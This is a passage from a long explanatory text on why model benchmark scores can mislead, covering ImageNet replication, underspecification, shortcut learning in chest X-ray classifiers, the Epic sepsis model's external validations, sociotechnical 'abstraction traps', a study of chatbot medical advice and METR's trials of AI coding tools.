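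In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether such selection had inflated a decade of results. They built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who were asked to select those that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class. They matched the new images to the old ones on this measure.

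Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test set went from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues divide the change in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the error, and D and D′ are the distributions from which the two sets were drawn. The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is any difference between the distributions, and the third is sampling error. Sampling error is at most about 1 point for 10,000 images, far too small to explain the fall.

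If reuse were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their developers had more results from the old test set to learn from. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

An improvement from 70% to 80% on the old test set corresponds to one from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new set, so the progress was real, at least on images of this kind. Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores on the new set mainly to small differences in how they had collected and filtered the data, and supported this by drawing three test sets from the same pool of photographs.

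| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Every image at 70% or more | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them, which is more than most of the improvements researchers had competed over.

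The matched set had a selection frequency close to the original's 71%, so it should not have been harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Suppose a pool contains 900 unclear images that 60% of people would select and 100 clear ones that 90% would select. If ten workers judge each image, about 150 of the unclear images and 93 of the clear ones will get at least eight votes. Most of the images that pass this threshold are therefore unclear ones that did so by chance. The original ImageNet images had already passed such a filter, so eight votes for one of them is better evidence that it is clear.

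Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, who selected the old images 85% of the time on average and the new ones 81%. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues had acknowledged that their results could not rule out a roughly equal loss from test-set reuse for every model. The correction greatly reduces how large that loss could be.

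Results on other benchmarks are similar. Liao and colleagues report little or no overfitting from reuse on several well-known datasets and in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though most of these were classification tasks. One possible reason is that the models are alike. Recht and colleagues noticed that many made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset to CIFAR-100 with fewer classes. If models get lucky and unlucky on the same items, choosing the best of 100 raises the score by much less than the 2.4 points in the example. These findings concern reusing a test set to choose between methods, and they do not show that training directly on the test questions is harmless.

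### Equal scores, different models

Even if their scores are sound, two equally accurate models can behave differently when the data change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) name underspecification as a key reason in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When many models score equally well, arbitrary details of training decide which one the developer gets. One such detail is the *random seed*, a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values.

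Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so early case numbers cannot tell them apart. But the share of people infected at the peak is

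1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, where R₀ = βD

which is 30% of the population in one case and 4.5% in the other. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started. More data from the same weeks would not have helped, but outside evidence on how long patients stay infectious would.

They then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on ordinary and altered images. The table includes ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

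| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, however, accuracy varied only slightly more than on ordinary images. Most of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet was common to all the copies, so underspecification cannot be its main explanation. Even when their overall accuracy was similar, two copies gave different answers, on average, for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

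The same pattern appeared in other fields. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic models of eye pressure from British data, choosing different representatives from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models did about equally well on other British participants, but their accuracy varied widely on non-British ones, and the correlation between their rankings on the two groups was only 0.135. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT scored how similar two sentences were, and their correlation with human ratings was always between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the more accurate versions did not have clearly stronger associations.

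If a model does not need a shortcut to reach its score, developers can remove the shortcut with little loss of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The models relied partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routines as well as the patient's condition, and how much they relied on it varied between random seeds. A version trained without the time stamps was just as accurate on the ordinary test data. The developers could find the weakness only because they had thought to change the times in the test records. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such *stress tests* for each application, since performance on one test is often a poor predictor of performance on another.

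### The collapsed-lung classifier

Some shortcuts improve the score, so training a model only for accuracy favours them. A well-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, close to a published result.

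A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain. Of the test images with a collapsed lung, 80% showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the model was weakest on the untreated patients who most needed it. The overall AUC of 0.87 may still be a fair estimate of performance on further images from the same collection, because drains would be just as common in them.

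The difference in AUC does not prove that the model detects drains, since doctors may drain the larger and more obvious collapses. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It found that models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, even in X-rays of people without a collapsed lung.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built training data in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. If half the images show a collapsed lung, a drain alone raises the probability of a collapsed lung to 75%, and the absence of a drain lowers it to 25%. A model that minimises log loss should use this information. The trained model had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drains and disease went together. Where they did not, its AUC was 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing,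 because it usually ranked images with a drain but no collapsed lung above images with a collapsed lung but no drain.

Kina and Petersen propose recalibrating the two groups as if the disease were equally common in both. In this example, that means dividing the odds by 3 for images with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for images without one. Suppose the model gives a patient with a drain a 90% probability of disease (odds of 9 to 1) and a patient without one 60% (1.5 to 1). The corrected odds are 3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1, or 75% and 82%, so the untreated patient now ranks higher.

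After recalibration, the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The network had therefore learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, but much of its near-perfect score had probably come from the drains. The test set had only 100 images, although the researchers averaged over ten training runs. The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut and record whether each patient has a drain.

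Average accuracy can still hide failures in newer models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports failures on particular diagnoses in models that process both images and text. Its main test uses ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from radiologists' written reports, so the study repeats the test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung.

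### When accurate models disagree

Scientists increasingly use a model's output as a measurement, much as they would use a reading from a thermometer. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that such a use requires *measurement stability*. Different models that a training process could legitimately produce to measure the same quantity should give matching values for the same observation, wherever the quantity keeps its meaning. In symbols, for all models m₁ and m₂ in this set, all observations o and all contexts c,

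m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

Here φ₁(o) and φ₂(o) are the features that each model takes from the observation o, since two instruments need not use the same sensors. The sign ≈ means equal up to a permissible change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Žliobaitė tested the idea with two linear models that estimate air temperature from a public set of air-quality readings. Both used absolute and relative humidity, and each also used two chemical sensors that the other did not. She trained them on the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The models had similar average errors, calibration and sensitivity to input noise, but the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

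Two models can have the same score on held-out data and still make different predictions. Suppose model A predicts temperatures 1 °C too high on hot days and 1 °C too low on cold days, while model B does the opposite. Both have an average squared error of 1, but A's predictions are 2 °C higher than B's on hot days and 2 °C lower on cold days.

Stability is only partly independent of accuracy, although Žliobaitė treats the two as independent. If two models each have a root-mean-square error of r on the same test data, their root-mean-square disagreement on those data cannot exceed 2r. Very accurate models therefore cannot disagree much on average on data like the test data, though they can on rare cases or new kinds of data.

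Her experiment also uses only one dataset and two linear models. Absolute and relative humidity together determine air temperature, but the relationship is curved, so some of the disagreement may come from fitting straight lines to it. The experiment shows that standard checks can miss a systematic disagreement, but not how common or large such disagreements are in the models scientists use.

Whether the disagreement matters depends on how the model is used. Either temperature model could be used to decide when to turn on the heating, if an error of 1 °C is acceptable. But if a weather station replaced A with B halfway through a long record, hot days would appear 2 °C cooler after the switch, and a researcher could mistake the change of model for a change in climate. Žliobaitė accepts that unstable models can still be useful for prediction, ranking and decision support.

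Disagreement between models can matter for prediction too, when the output decides what happens to a particular person. Two yes-or-no models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 loan applicants make 100 mistakes each, so they can disagree about up to 200 people. The bank gets the same accuracy from either model, but the choice of random seed may decide whether those applicants get a loan.

Žliobaitė recommends training several models, measuring how much they disagree, and preferring a more stable method even if it is slightly less accurate. This check needs no labels, so developers can also run it on new, unlabelled data. Large disagreements show that at least some of the models are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Several models trained on the chest X-rays could agree closely because they had all learned to detect drains.

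## New populations, places and times

Held-out test data come from the same source as the training data, so they cannot show how a model will perform in another hospital or country, or five years later. That depends largely on how the new data differ from the old.

### Case mix, prevalence and meaning

Let x stand for a patient's features and y for the outcome. The probability of meeting a particular combination is

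P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among patients with features x.

A change in *case mix* is a change in P(x), the distribution of patient characteristics. A hospital in a retirement town treats more elderly patients, but a 75-year-old with given symptoms may have the same risk there as anywhere else. A change in *prevalence* is a change in P(y), or how common the outcome is. When the flu season starts, more people have flu but their symptoms are the same as before, so a fever is more likely to be caused by flu.

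The relation between features and outcome can also change for other reasons. If doctors in one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient, an order is a sign of high risk, but it does not indicate high risk in a hospital that tests everyone on arrival.

Any of these changes can also happen in one place over time. Coston and colleagues warn that a new policy or a change in the population can soon undermine a system that was valid when its developers tested it. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe climate change as a large-scale distribution shift and cite evidence that weather models generalise better when their training data are more recent.

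Prevalence strongly affects how far people can trust an alarm. Suppose a test flags 80% of the patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 patients in two clinics.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
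| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The overall error rate is lower in the second clinic, 10.2% compared with 12%, because most patients there are healthy and the test is usually right about healthy people. A test that never gave a positive result would have an error rate of only 2% there.

If the clinics differ only in prevalence, developers can correct the probabilities. The odds of having the condition are 1 to 4 in the first clinic and 1 to 49 in the second, so they multiply each patient's odds by 4/49. An alarm that meant odds of 2 to 1 in the first clinic means odds of 8 to 49 in the second, a probability of 14%.

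### Estimating error before the move

If only the case mix changes, developers can estimate a model's error in the new population before they have any outcomes from it. They reuse the old test cases and give more weight to the kinds that are more common in the new population:

R_new(f) = E_old[w(X) × ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

E_old is the average over the old population.

Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older ones. Older patients make up 20% of the hospital where it was built, so its error rate there is 8%. In a new hospital they make up half. Each younger patient in the old test set gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated error is

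0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%

This calculation assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both populations. It also assumes overlap, meaning every kind of case in the new population also occurs in the old one. If the first hospital never treated children, its records contain no information about the model's errors on children, and calculating a child's weight would require dividing by zero.

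Even with some overlap, the estimate may be imprecise. A weighted sample gives roughly the same precision as (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted cases. In the example, 1,000 test cases give the precision of 640. If older patients made up 2% of patients at the old hospital and 90% at the new one, 1,000 test cases would give the precision of only about 25.

Developers can check for overlap without outcomes, but they need outcomes from the new place to check that the relation is unchanged. A change in prevalence usually changes the relation, as the fever example shows. The weights should then depend on the outcome instead of the features.

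### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is hard to recognise early, but prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

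At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. If they had reassessed patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, the figure would have been 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

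The model could help most with patients whose doctors had not yet acted. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Of the sepsis patients it missed, 60% received timely antibiotics.

The gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects changes in label and timing as well as a change of hospital, and the study's results don't show how much each contributed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Epic disputed the study, though Singh said that the company's analysis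 was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

A comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022, provides better evidence for the effect of place. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Higher prevalence alone would not lower the AUC and would make a larger share of alarms correct. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, which would be an effect of case mix.

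### Did the model anticipate doctors or follow them?

The first version's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. A model with such inputs can predict sepsis accurately without adding to what the doctor knows.

Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 77,000 adults at the same Michigan hospitals, about 5% of whom had sepsis. When they used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

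In another study, reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the model's score reached its higher, more accurate thresholds. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* and concluded that a random alert would have had similar specificity. The alert was active during their study, so it may have influenced the orders they used to identify sepsis.

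### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They defined sepsis as suspected infection with new organ damage, following Sepsis-3. They took a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate blood test as the moment the clinician recognised sepsis.

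| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians' recognition, for cases caught | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

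The new version did better than the old one at every site and mostly kept its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is strong evidence of improvement. But most alarms were still false, and the right threshold varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

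Other evaluations give more mixed results on timing. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. For Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they used only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This offers limited reassurance because they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotics. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. In the four-system study, timing the comparison by lactate orders lowered the AUC by at most 0.02, so the size of this effect remains uncertain.

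A model that predicts Sepsis-3 a few hours ahead may also warn too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians might act differently on a busy ward, but the result suggests that Sepsis-3 onset is a poor label for when to start treatment.

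The AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. In the Massachusetts data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Healthier patients are easy to rank below those with sepsis, so including many of them raises the score. With the other two definitions of sepsis, the same model had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.85 in the same hospitals.

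Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays at another Massachusetts system. Their results show why the prevalence calculation above can mislead. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% compared with 0.7%), but only 13.7% of alarms for the older patients were correct, compared with 22.9% for the younger. The 22.9% is imprecise because the younger group had only 54 cases. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, alarms for the older patients would have been correct much more often. But specificity was only 67.8% for older patients, compared with 99.2% for younger ones, presumably because many older patients had other illnesses that raised their scores.

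Tuttle and colleagues also compared two ways of calculating the AUC. Researchers usually take one score per patient: the highest in a period before sepsis for those who develop it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. But doctors receive alerts throughout a stay and do not know which patients will develop sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues tested each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

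Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.84 for predictions over the same eight hours. Local training may explain some of the difference, but so may the way the AUC was calculated. Most sepsis begins early in a stay, so giving higher scores soon after arrival can raise an AUC that pools all hours, but not one that compares patients at the same hour of their stay.

Models can also perform more consistently across settings than the simpler rules they replace. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with only 37.7% in intensive care. Scores based on fixed rules became less accurate where their variables were less strongly associated with sepsis, while machine learning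 models were more stable. The percentages partly reflect how many patients each department treats, since small associations are easier to detect in large samples.

### Rankings carry over better than scores

Version 2 had a higher AUC than version 1 in all four health systems, although each version's AUC varied between systems. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in image classification, where accuracy fell sharply on a rebuilt ImageNet test set but the ranking of models hardly changed. However, they deliberately made the new images similar to the old ones.

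*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 kinds of neural network on 12 other image datasets, including food, cars and textures. The table shows how closely the networks' accuracy on ImageNet correlated with their accuracy on the other datasets.

| How they adapted the networks to the new task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Kept the features learned from ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on them | 0.99 |
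| Continued training the whole network | 0.96 |
| Trained the network from scratch, all datasets | 0.55 |
| Trained from scratch, larger datasets only | 0.86 |
| Trained from scratch, datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples | 0.29 |

The high correlation for fixed features depended on training all the networks on ImageNet in the same way. With publicly available versions of the networks, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point but changed accuracy on the new tasks about as much as replacing the worst network with the best. This resembles the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues found, because networks with nearly equal ImageNet scores had learned features that differed greatly in how useful they were for other tasks.

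In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have reached the same conclusions about network designs with a very different benchmark. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet. They selected web images by comparing captions with class definitions, and no human checked the labels. They then trained nine designs from scratch, giving each the same tuning budget.

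The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so on both datasets the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the oldest. This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet was not specific to its images or its careful labels. However, researchers retrained these designs on the new data, and a hospital usually cannot assume the same of a finished model it buys. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending the result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

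Liao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer. In *algorithm transfer*, one method's advantage over a baseline carries over to another problem. For example, ResNet outperformed an older design, VGG, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *learning problem transfer*, which concerns all methods together, progress on one problem generally goes with progress on another. One method may transfer well even if progress in general does not, and progress may carry over for years and then level off.

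They expect transfer to weaken as tasks become less alike, and cite chest X-rays as an example. Pretraining on ImageNet improves a model's performance on a chest X-ray benchmark, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not likely to do better on that benchmark. Researchers often have little evidence about how far their results carry over. In a sample of 103 machine learning papers, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

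Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about their error rates on image classification in general. The size of an improvement is also less certain than the ranking. When experts allowed several correct labels per image, the models stayed in the same order but the gains between them shrank. A stable ranking is enough to choose between two products, but a hospital also needs to know how many alarms its nurses will receive, which a ranking doesn't show.

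### One external test or repeated local ones?

In medicine, researchers usually ask for external validation, a test on patients from elsewhere, before they trust a prediction model. Two papers from 2023 challenged the idea that one such test is enough. Van Calster and colleagues called theirs *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and Youssef and colleagues argued for replacing one-off external validation with recurring local validation.

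The sepsis evidence supports local testing. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, so one system's result would have been a poor guide to another's. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend that each institution test version 2 locally, and Ostermayer and colleagues reached the same conclusion about version 1. Local training strengthens the case because it gives each hospital a different model. A test at Emory can show that the training procedure works well there, but not how well the model trained at Michigan will perform.

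Testing also has to continue after a model is introduced, because patients, records and treatments change. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance, but their study period lasted less than six months.

A hospital that tests the model against its own billing codes could repeat the fault that outside researchers found in the first version. Local tests are also less precise at small hospitals, which have few cases. The critical access hospitals in the Massachusetts study, which are small and mostly rural, recorded 102 cases of Sepsis-3 in 11,215 encounters. If a model detected 60% of those cases, the margin of error would be about 9.5 percentage points, so a serious decline in performance could go unnoticed for months.

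A study across several hospitals can use the same definition at each one and include enough patients to show where a model tends to fail. Each hospital can then use its own data to set the threshold and watch for changes. Small hospitals could pool their results, provided their patients and record-keeping are similar enough for the combined figure to apply to each hospital.

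## People, organisations and routines around the model

A hospital can learn from a local test how often a sepsis alarm will be correct, but not whether patients will do better. Patient outcomes also depend on who receives the alarm and how they respond. A nurse who has already dealt with twenty false alarms that day may ignore the next one, and a correct alarm at 3 a.m. achieves little if no doctor is free to see the patient.

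People who adopt a model usually want to know about a difference:

effect of the model = average outcome with the model in use − average outcome without it

Both averages depend on the socio-technical conditions, and a test of the model alone measures neither of them.

### Abstraction traps

Programmers learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, which lets them use the same method to predict loan defaults and reoffending. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit of abstraction leads researchers to leave out the social setting, and they describe five "traps" that result. They write about fairness, but most of their reasoning applies to other claims about a model.

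The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system that a claim is about. In many American courts, a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool's developer may guarantee that the tool will treat racial groups almost equally at certain thresholds. But the judge makes the decision, and Selbst and colleagues cite evidence that judges do not follow the scores consistently.

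Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30% of the defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group, but in the second group they also detain one in five of the people the tool would release. The second group's detention rate is then 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 44%, which is 14 percentage points higher than the first group's, even though the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both.

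The *portability trap* is the assumption that a tool built for one social setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had allowed for different electrical sockets, but not for how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity, which a laboratory test of the generator would not have revealed.

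Differences between courts can cause the same problem, even when the task is identical. The previous section described changes of setting as changes in P(x, y), the distribution of features and outcomes. Selbst and colleagues object that this leaves out too much. Two courts might have identical defendants, but one requires judges to explain any departure from the score while the other lets them ignore the score. Reweighting the test data would not reveal this difference.

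The *formalism trap* is the belief that a formula can fully capture a contested idea such as fairness. Which errors should be equally common across groups depends on the setting. If an employer's software wrongly passes a CV, the employer holds an unnecessary interview, but if a court's software wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous, the defendant may stay in jail. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a tool changes the organisation that adopts it. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the scanners and interpret the results. The *solutionism trap* is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

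These arguments are conceptual and do not show how often or how much the traps matter. To find out, researchers have to measure what happens when people use a model.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

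The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
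| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the participants with a model named a relevant condition, for example, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%. Participants who used a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

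Participants often gave the models incomplete information, then failed to use much of what the models suggested. The models suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants had little success in picking out the right ones.

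The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

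The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Its participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The comparison with the control group is still strong evidence that a model can have the necessary knowledge without helping the people who consult it. Doctors can have similar difficulties. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in the other, AI helped physicians only slightly with diagnosis.

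### Experienced programmers

Programmers know how to describe a software problem and can check the answer, so we might expect them to benefit more, and in laboratory experiments they generally have. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features cut their time on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned that the effect might differ with other tools and at other times.

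Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested programmers on their own work instead. The evaluator METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects with strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. They measured

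S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers had defined each task before the random draw, so they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects.

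It may also have been short-lived. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. S was −18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%). These figures suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero.

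METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off.

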